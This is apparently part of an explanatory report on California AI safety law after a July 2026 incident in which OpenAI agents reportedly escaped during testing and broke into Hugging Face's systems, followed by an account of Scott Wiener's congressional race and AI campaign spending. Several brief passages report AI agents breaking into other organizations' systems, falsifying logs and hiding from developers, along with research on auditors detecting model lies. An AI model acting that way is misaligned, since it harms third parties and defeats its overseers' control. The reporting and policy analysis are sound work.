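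SB 1047 would have required an auditor to assess OpenAI's internal controls, which would have meant examining much of what OpenAI kept out of the voluntary investigation. The weakness is that OpenAI would have chosen and paid the auditor.

SB 1047's penalties could have applied to a break-in of this size, but only if the attorney general proved a violation. The break-in alone would not have shown that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care against critical harms. If the attorney general had proved such a failure and that it led to the break-in, OpenAI could have faced a penalty of $10 million or more, damages, and a court order to improve containment. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for ordinary negligence with or without SB 1047.

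In late July, Wiener still described SB 53 to KQED as a strong law, which he had worked hard with the governor to make "meaningful and impactful". By September, when he was running for Pelosi's seat in Congress, he was stressing what the state had lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The positions are compatible, since SB 53 can be worth having and still be weaker than SB 1047.

### The reaction in Sacramento

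Newsom's office did not concede that the veto had been a mistake. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that he had signed SB 53 and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department's review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine whom the law applies to. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is where the problem arose in July. Only the legislature can add to the list of incidents, because the department can only make recommendations and the OES has no power to expand the list.

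Newsom did respond in other ways. He issued an executive order in September directing state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety, and he planned to do more before leaving office in January, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026).

At the October 27 oversight hearing on SB 53, legislators asked company executives about cases of lost control. Bauer-Kahan said it was not acceptable to put such models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences". She promised a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the legislature returned.

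The same month, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that courts should have the power to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to Leathley. In 2024 the company had been wary of the court orders that SB 1047 allowed. The issue concerned Anthropic directly, since it had found three cases in which its own models broke into other organizations' systems during tests.

### The attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) had reported in February that he was already building an AI accountability program while investigating sexualized images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok.

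Bonta may have better tools against OpenAI than SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico story, notes that he was among the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model. If OpenAI broke it, Bonta might not need to show that the break-in met any definition in SB 53. In the same summary, he says he is watching whether AI companies comply with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, all of which are older and more general than SB 53.

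Other states acted sooner. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, a member of the coalition, announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Bird and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, are both Republicans, so Trump's opposition to state AI laws did not stop officials in his own party from pursuing an AI company.

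### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls.

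These changes would address what happened to Hugging Face. Because the proposed definition uses the word "could," it would cover dangerous behavior before a victim suffers any loss, whereas SB 53 mostly applies only after someone is hurt. The definition would not cover an agent that falsified its logs and hid from its developer but never touched another company's systems. OpenAI's two proposals also would not bring back mandatory outside audits.

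Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, interviewed Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems. Kimura thought the new rules could protect OpenAI from competition, because smaller developers would find monitoring staff and technology harder to afford. OpenAI had said that its stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays". In 2025 it had used a similar argument against state rules, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

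The objection has limited force as long as the new duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would matter more if the state extended them to smaller developers, which Kimura thinks it might eventually do. He also accepted that the protections might still be necessary.

OpenAI had other reasons to make the request, since several attorneys general were already asking questions and supporting regulation made the company look responsible. Those motives don't make the proposal worse, and the request weakens the argument that monitoring models during development is impractical, because it came from a company that would have to do the monitoring.

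### Lofgren, Khanna and the federal alternative

Mission Local contacted the House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill.

Khanna said it would be better to regulate AI at the federal level. He wanted an AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model gets rewards for reaching its goals. He called this "the exact issue that caused" the OpenAI incident. The agents escaped during testing, not training, but reinforcement learning could well have already taught them to pursue a goal by whatever means worked.

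In September he went further, calling for a new federal agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and airplanes, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan Times. He also backed "kill switches" to shut down AI systems that behave dangerously.

Khanna has been consistent about which government should regulate AI, but not about how strictly. In 2024 he signed the letter that called the dangers behind SB 1047 hypothetical. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but not to get a license. Federal regulators must approve a nuclear reactor before it operates and a new airliner before it carries passengers. If Khanna's agency worked the same way, it would restrict AI developers much more than Wiener's bill would have.

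Congress still had no such law ready, and the Wall Street Journal saw "little indication" that it would pass one, but lawmakers were more active than before. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a bill that would require developers to test their models with government experts, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped to make progress on it. House Democrats were considering creating a select committee on AI if they won a majority in November.

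### The return of the audit

In 2026, legislators in California and Illinois took up the auditing that Wiener had twice failed to get into law:

| Law or bill | What it does | Does it make developers undergo an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Creates a commission to write voluntary AI safety standards | No |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors and sets rules for them | No |
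| Illinois SB 315 | Requires outside safety auditors | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Regulates frontier developers' safety practices | Apparently not |

EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* describes how SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, would work together. Under SB 813, a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials would write safety standards for different industries and uses of AI, much as other bodies do for electrical equipment and green buildings. Under AB 1405, people who audit AI systems against such standards could join a state registry if they met rules on ethics and financial independence. An earlier version of AB 1405, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, also barred registered auditors from retaliating against employees who reported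 the auditors' misconduct.

Neither bill would require OpenAI or anyone else to hire an auditor. But the bills could make a later mandate easier to pass and enforce by starting to create the agreed standards that AI evaluators lacked.

SB 813 passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The legislature gave the bill final approval at the end of August, as MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reported. The two lawmakers behind the bills had announced in June that neither bill would take effect unless both became law.

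KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, by State Representative Daniel Didech, as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. If so, New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, does not require them. Illinois may therefore require developers that operate nationally to undergo the kind of audit that California removed from its own bill.

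In early September, Didech, Wiener and Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, also asked the leading AI companies to agree among themselves on how fast to develop new models and have outside parties verify their compliance. The legislators said this was no substitute for government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

A requirement to hire an auditor does not by itself determine what the auditor can see. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, using small neural networks as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large the auditing network was. In an audit of whether models treated two groups differently, asking more questions and using a larger network helped more than seeing inside the model. In another, the auditor had to detect whether a developer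 had swapped a model's real answer for a different one, and access to the internal workings was decisive. In the third, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models and needed only limited access to their internal workings.

These were laboratory exercises, and most of the models were tiny compared with anything SB 53 covers. But the results suggest that legislators should decide what they want an audit to find before deciding how much access to require. An auditor trying to establish whether a company is hiding something probably needs more access than an auditor checking for bias.

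California had not changed SB 53's reporting rules by late November, when Goyal and colleagues described the same narrow list of incidents. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of the bills Bauer-Kahan has promised would go to his successor. Wiener had predicted in February, before the break-in, that mandatory audits could return under the next governor.

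## Wiener's race for Pelosi's seat in Congress

Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in the House of Representatives in November 2026. He beat Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat and San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. His win is some evidence that sponsoring AI regulation does not badly hurt a politician, since he had spent two years bargaining with and fighting the AI industry in its home city. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, so her choice of Chan could look like a consequence of that bill.

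### From the early launch to the November count

Wiener had wanted the seat for years but held off in deference to Pelosi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi’s seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026). KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reports that he had pledged to run only if she announced that she would not seek reelection. But he launched his campaign on October 22, 2025, when Pelosi had not yet said whether she wanted another term, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025). Wiener reportedly expected her to announce her plans within weeks. She announced her retirement in early November, but his early start appeared to annoy her.

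*Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, a post on the forum LessWrong from that October, asked people worried about AI to give him money. It advised current and soon-to-be federal lobbyists to consider waiting until Pelosi had retired.

In May 2026, Pelosi endorsed Chan, whose campaign had struggled until then. Chan had moved to San Francisco from Hong Kong at 13, worked as an aide to several Democratic politicians, and been a supervisor since 2020. In California, the two candidates with the most votes in the June primary advance to the November election, regardless of party. With about half the votes counted on primary night, Wiener had 41.3 percent, Chan 28.6 percent and Saikat Chakrabarti 14.9 percent, according to SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026). Chakrabarti, a former technology entrepreneur running to Wiener's left, had put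 nearly $10 million of his own money into the race.

Chan conceded on November 4, the day after the general election. Wiener then led her 55.5 percent to 44.5, with 57 percent of the ballots counted, according to Associated Press figures in The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*. Chan expected the margin to "narrow significantly", but to overtake him she would have needed to win the remaining ballots by about 15 points.

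Chakrabarti had endorsed Chan after the primary, and Chan's share in that partial November count is close to the 43.5 percent the two had together on primary night. The primary and November electorates differ, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the city's left lined up behind Chan and most other voters behind Wiener. That would be a familiar division in San Francisco politics, and it can be explained without AI as an issue.

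### Whether SB 1047 cost him Pelosi's endorsement

Pelosi gave other reasons for backing Chan. She had spent years helping women into positions of power and thought that no longer enough women held them. "We have to have women at the table," she told NBC News. In her endorsement she also praised Chan's work on health care, education and labor, and her story as an immigrant.

Many observers suspected that Pelosi had another reason for endorsing Chan and saw it as a rebuke to Wiener for entering the race before Pelosi had announced her retirement, according to CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes*. This explanation fits the timing much better than SB 1047 does. Pelosi had attacked the bill 21 months before the endorsement, and CBS News still describes Wiener as her longtime political ally. He had broken his pledge only seven months before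 the endorsement.

Chan would also have been an odd choice for anyone trying to punish support for AI regulation. Mission Local (2026) reported in May that she and Chakrabarti had both called for regulating AI too, so Pelosi could not have expected Chan to side with AI companies in Congress.

In 2024, people suspected that Pelosi opposed Wiener's bill because he might one day run against her daughter for the seat. Another theory is that she opposed his candidacy because of the bill. Both theories assume that the two decisions must be connected because both went against Wiener. The fight over SB 1047 may have left some ill feeling and made it easier for her to oppose his candidacy, but nobody has produced evidence of this, and Wiener's early entry into the race is enough to explain the rebuke.

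Other prominent Democrats split in ways that have little to do with AI. Senator Adam Schiff and former mayor Willie Brown supported Chan. The state and local Democratic parties, Attorney General Rob Bonta, Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas and more than half of the city's supervisors supported Wiener, the Los Angeles Times reported. So did Representative Sam Liccardo, whom an industry-funded committee had endorsed. His support suggests that the AI industry's allies in Congress were not uniting against Wiener.

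Housing divided the two candidates more clearly. Wiener had spent his career overriding local objections to new apartments, and his campaign presented Chan as someone who blocked everything. Organized labor was divided but leaned toward Chan. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the California Teachers Association supported her, while the public employees' union AFSCME backed Wiener. Wiener also opposed two wealth taxes on the ballot, a one-time state tax on billionaires and a San Francisco tax on the largest businesses. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that his opposition matched the priorities of two top donors to a super PAC supporting him.

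The war in Gaza caused Wiener the most visible trouble. At a debate in January he declined to say whether Israel had committed genocide, and days later he said it had. The reversal angered major Jewish organizations and didn't satisfy everyone on the left, and he lost his leadership role in the legislature's Jewish caucus over it. In June protesters harassed him at the San Francisco Trans March until, by his account, he had to leave. "It is a hard year to be a lefty Jew running for Congress," he said, as quoted in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Scott Wiener, ‘lefty Jew’ who said Israel committed genocide, advances*. Gaza can't easily explain Pelosi's decision, though, because Chan wanted a full arms embargo on Israel, which put her further from Pelosi's position than Wiener was.

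### Who spent money because of AI

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future, which favors lighter regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs, supports candidates who want more government oversight. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it as a counterweight.

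Leading the Future doesn't appear to have spent anything against Wiener. *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, in The New Republic, reports that the network's Democratic arm, Think Big, had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries by September. It names a candidate for each race, 14 whom Think Big supported and one whom it opposed, Alex Bores of New York. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office in July also says Bores was the only candidate the network had opposed. The Information wrote in June that the two sides weren't facing each other in any other race "so far". The network didn't oppose Wiener in the primary, but these accounts stop well before November, so they don't rule out a late attack.

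The AI industry had good reason to leave Wiener alone. All three leading candidates wanted to regulate AI, so spending money to defeat him would only have helped elect another supporter of regulation. An attack from billionaires might even have helped him in San Francisco. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, the millions that Leading the Future spent against Bores encouraged other wealthy people to spend millions supporting him. The industry's decision therefore doesn't show that it had forgiven Wiener, or that it would stay out of a race between another author of an AI bill and an opponent of regulation.

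The AI money in San Francisco went to Wiener. Public First Action was already supporting him by June. In October it reportedly put in another $3 million, possibly more than Chan's whole campaign had received (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, citing Punchbowl News).

It is misleading to call this Anthropic's money, as press reports often did. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two gifts, about half of what the group had raised. But Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred the group from using the first gift in federal races. When Anthropic announced the second in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

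The restriction probably mattered less than it sounds. Tax rules don't let a nonprofit like Public First Action make elections its main activity, which people usually take to mean it must spend less than half its money on them. If Anthropic's $40 million pays for public education, the group can spend almost as much from other donors on campaigns without breaking that rule. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favors regulation. It isn't clear whether any of that money was spent on Wiener's race.

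Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Wiener's campaign. One person can give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so these sums are much smaller, but the candidate decides how to spend them. Transformer found in federal filings that Anthropic employees had given Wiener more than $110,000 by the end of March. He and Bores were the top two recipients of their donations. Both also raised money from people at AI safety organizations, including Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which had advised Wiener on his first outline in 2023.

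Mission Local reported in August that seventeen OpenAI employees had given Wiener a total of $93,000, although their company's president was funding the other side. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic supplied only a small share of his money. He had raised more than $3.5 million from individuals by the spring, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener’s super PAC is a dark-money mess*, and donations from Anthropic employees come to about 3 percent of that.

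### AI as a campaign issue

Wiener campaigned on his AI record. His campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) says that no American legislator before him had shown that it was possible to stand up to the technology giants and regulate AI broadly. This exaggerates his achievement with SB 53, which several of the biggest companies had accepted with little objection. He promised to extend California's AI safety and net neutrality rules to the whole country. He also wanted to tax the profits that corporations make by replacing workers with AI, an issue that probably mattered more to most voters than catastrophic risk.

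His rivals attacked him for being too close to the industry. According to New India Abroad, Chakrabarti said that Wiener had met AI lobbyists and then watered down his regulations until they were "practically meaningless", and that an AI super PAC was now rewarding him. The first charge is partly true. Wiener's office discussed SB 53 with Anthropic and an industry trade group, and the final law requires much less than SB 1047 would have. But he made the biggest concessions after Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill, and although SB 53 is weak in places, it is not meaningless.

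The claim about a reward is less convincing. Public First Action and the Anthropic employees who supported Wiener also supported Bores, and the bill Bores got through New York's legislature had stricter terms than SB 53. People paying for weak regulation would be very unlikely to choose those two. They more plausibly wanted members of Congress who took AI risk seriously. Anthropic and its staff may also benefit from rules that bind their competitors, so voters could reasonably ask how independent Wiener would be.

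At a debate in October, Wiener said that he had regulated AI, and Chan questioned his independence because an AI-backed group was spending millions to support him (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). His work on AI therefore created a problem for him in the campaign, because people who liked that work were spending money to help him.

On September 3, two months before the election, Wiener joined Bores and Didech's appeal to the leading companies to agree on a pace for new models. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face was still in the news. This was a stronger position than he had taken in either of his bills, neither of which set a pace for the industry.

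The September appeal asked companies to build more powerful models more slowly, not to stop building them. This was consistent with what Wiener had said since 2023, when he presented his first outline as a way to make AI development safer. It also let the companies decide the right pace, at least until governments acted, which would seem inadequate to someone who thinks the next generation of models could be catastrophic. The position was fairly comfortable for a candidate in San Francisco, since he could ask for more caution than the law required without telling thousands of voters in the industry that their work should stop.

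After the election, Wiener listed AI among his priorities, saying that people and "not massive corporations" should decide what works for the country. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, writes that Wiener will join a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively, but that it's unclear how much influence a freshman will have. He chaired the Budget Committee in the California Senate and starts in Washington without that kind of power.

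### The Connie Chan chatbot

The biggest AI controversy of the race was over a campaign chatbot, not catastrophic risk. In early August, Wiener's campaign launched ConnieChan.ai, a chatbot that posed as his opponent, Connie Chan, and mocked her record. Its slogan was "Let's do nothing together." Visitors could click on topics such as "Blocking Housing", and the bot would boast about the bus lanes Chan had voted against. SFist's *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot* (2026) found that when visitors asked about homelessness, the bot said this was outside its expertise and steered them back to the prepared topics.

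Wiener's parody chatbot of Connie Chan used Anthropic's technology. In Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic*, Chan's spokesperson, Ian Krager, called Wiener "bought and paid for by Big AI" and said it was never a good idea for a man to put words in a woman's mouth. Wiener's spokesperson, Joe Arellano, replied that the bot's answers contained no lies and that the campaign had wanted to "lean into the AI craze" in the city.

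Gazetteer SF also noticed that campaign staff could read what people typed. The bot's privacy policy told visitors not to enter anything sensitive, but the warning wasn't on the main page or in the chat window, which reflected poorly on Wiener as the author of an AI transparency law.

In a joint letter, Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned the chatbot as a "gross misuse of technology" and objected that it attacked Chan, a woman of color, in ways often used to undermine women in politics. On August 7 Wiener announced that he was shutting it down and removing the billboards that advertised it. He admitted that he had "clearly missed the mark" (Maxwell, 2026, *Scott Wiener Removes Connie Chan Chatbot After Backlash From Pelosi, Other Democrats*). Two weeks later a group of women in the city's Democratic politics dismissed the affair as "fake outrage" and organized a rally for him (Barmann,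 2026, *Group of SF Democratic Women Rally to Support Scott Wiener*).

Other candidates were using AI in similar ways that summer. Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, released an advertisement with fictional versions of Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom sharing a lavish meal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to replace Pelosi enters the AI group chat* (2026). Wiener's mistake was using AI to speak as a Chinese American woman and make her sound ridiculous, which would have caused trouble even if an actor had done it. Using AI still made him an easy target because he was asking voters to trust his judgment about the technology.

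The episode doesn't seem to have hurt Wiener much. Just before the launch, a poll commissioned by Chan's campaign put her five points behind him, and in the partial November count she was 11 points behind. Her campaign's poll may have overstated her support, so these figures don't show that he gained ground, but they give no sign that his support collapsed.

### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former Palantir engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's counterpart to SB 53. In 2026 he ran for the seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. Leading the Future made him its first target and released an ad against him in late 2025, according to NOTUS. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

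The table combines Transformer's and Mission Local's figures for employees with Scripps News' figure for Think Big, which Scripps took from federal records:

| Source of money | Wiener | Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees, direct, to the end of March | More than $110,000 | $186,000 |
| OpenAI employees, direct, as reported in August | $93,000 | $86,000 |
| Public First Action and its affiliates | In favor, including a reported $3 million in October | In favor |
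| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Apparently nothing against him up to September | More than $8 million against him |

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who wanted Bores to win, disagreed. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin concluded that Leading the Future knew it was not responsible because it had not celebrated the result. This is weak evidence, since a group that voters dislike may have other reasons not to gloat. But Bores' explanation is also convenient for a losing candidate. He had wealthy allies too, and his opponents used this support to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires, much as Chan accused Wiener.

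By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and Public First Action had won every race it entered except Bores'. These records don't show how much the networks' support helped, because both had probably chosen many candidates who were going to win anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Bores' primary was the only election up to late June in which the two sides had fought each other. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

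The two races don't establish that industry opposition decides whether a sponsor of AI regulation wins. Bores lost after the industry opposed him and Wiener won without such opposition, but many other explanations fit those results. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the State Senate since 2016 and led from the start, while Bores was running in another state, against other people, in a party primary. Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the $8 million spent against him, or how Wiener would have done if he had faced the same spending. Even with a survey of voters in both districts, it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of housing, Gaza or name recognition.

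Wiener's victory shows that writing an AI safety law is not enough by itself to keep a politician out of Congress. The two campaigns also show that such a law attracts money from people who care about AI risk, and that its opponents will spend millions against an author they think they can beat. That $8 million might discourage a state legislator with similar ambitions even if it changed no votes.
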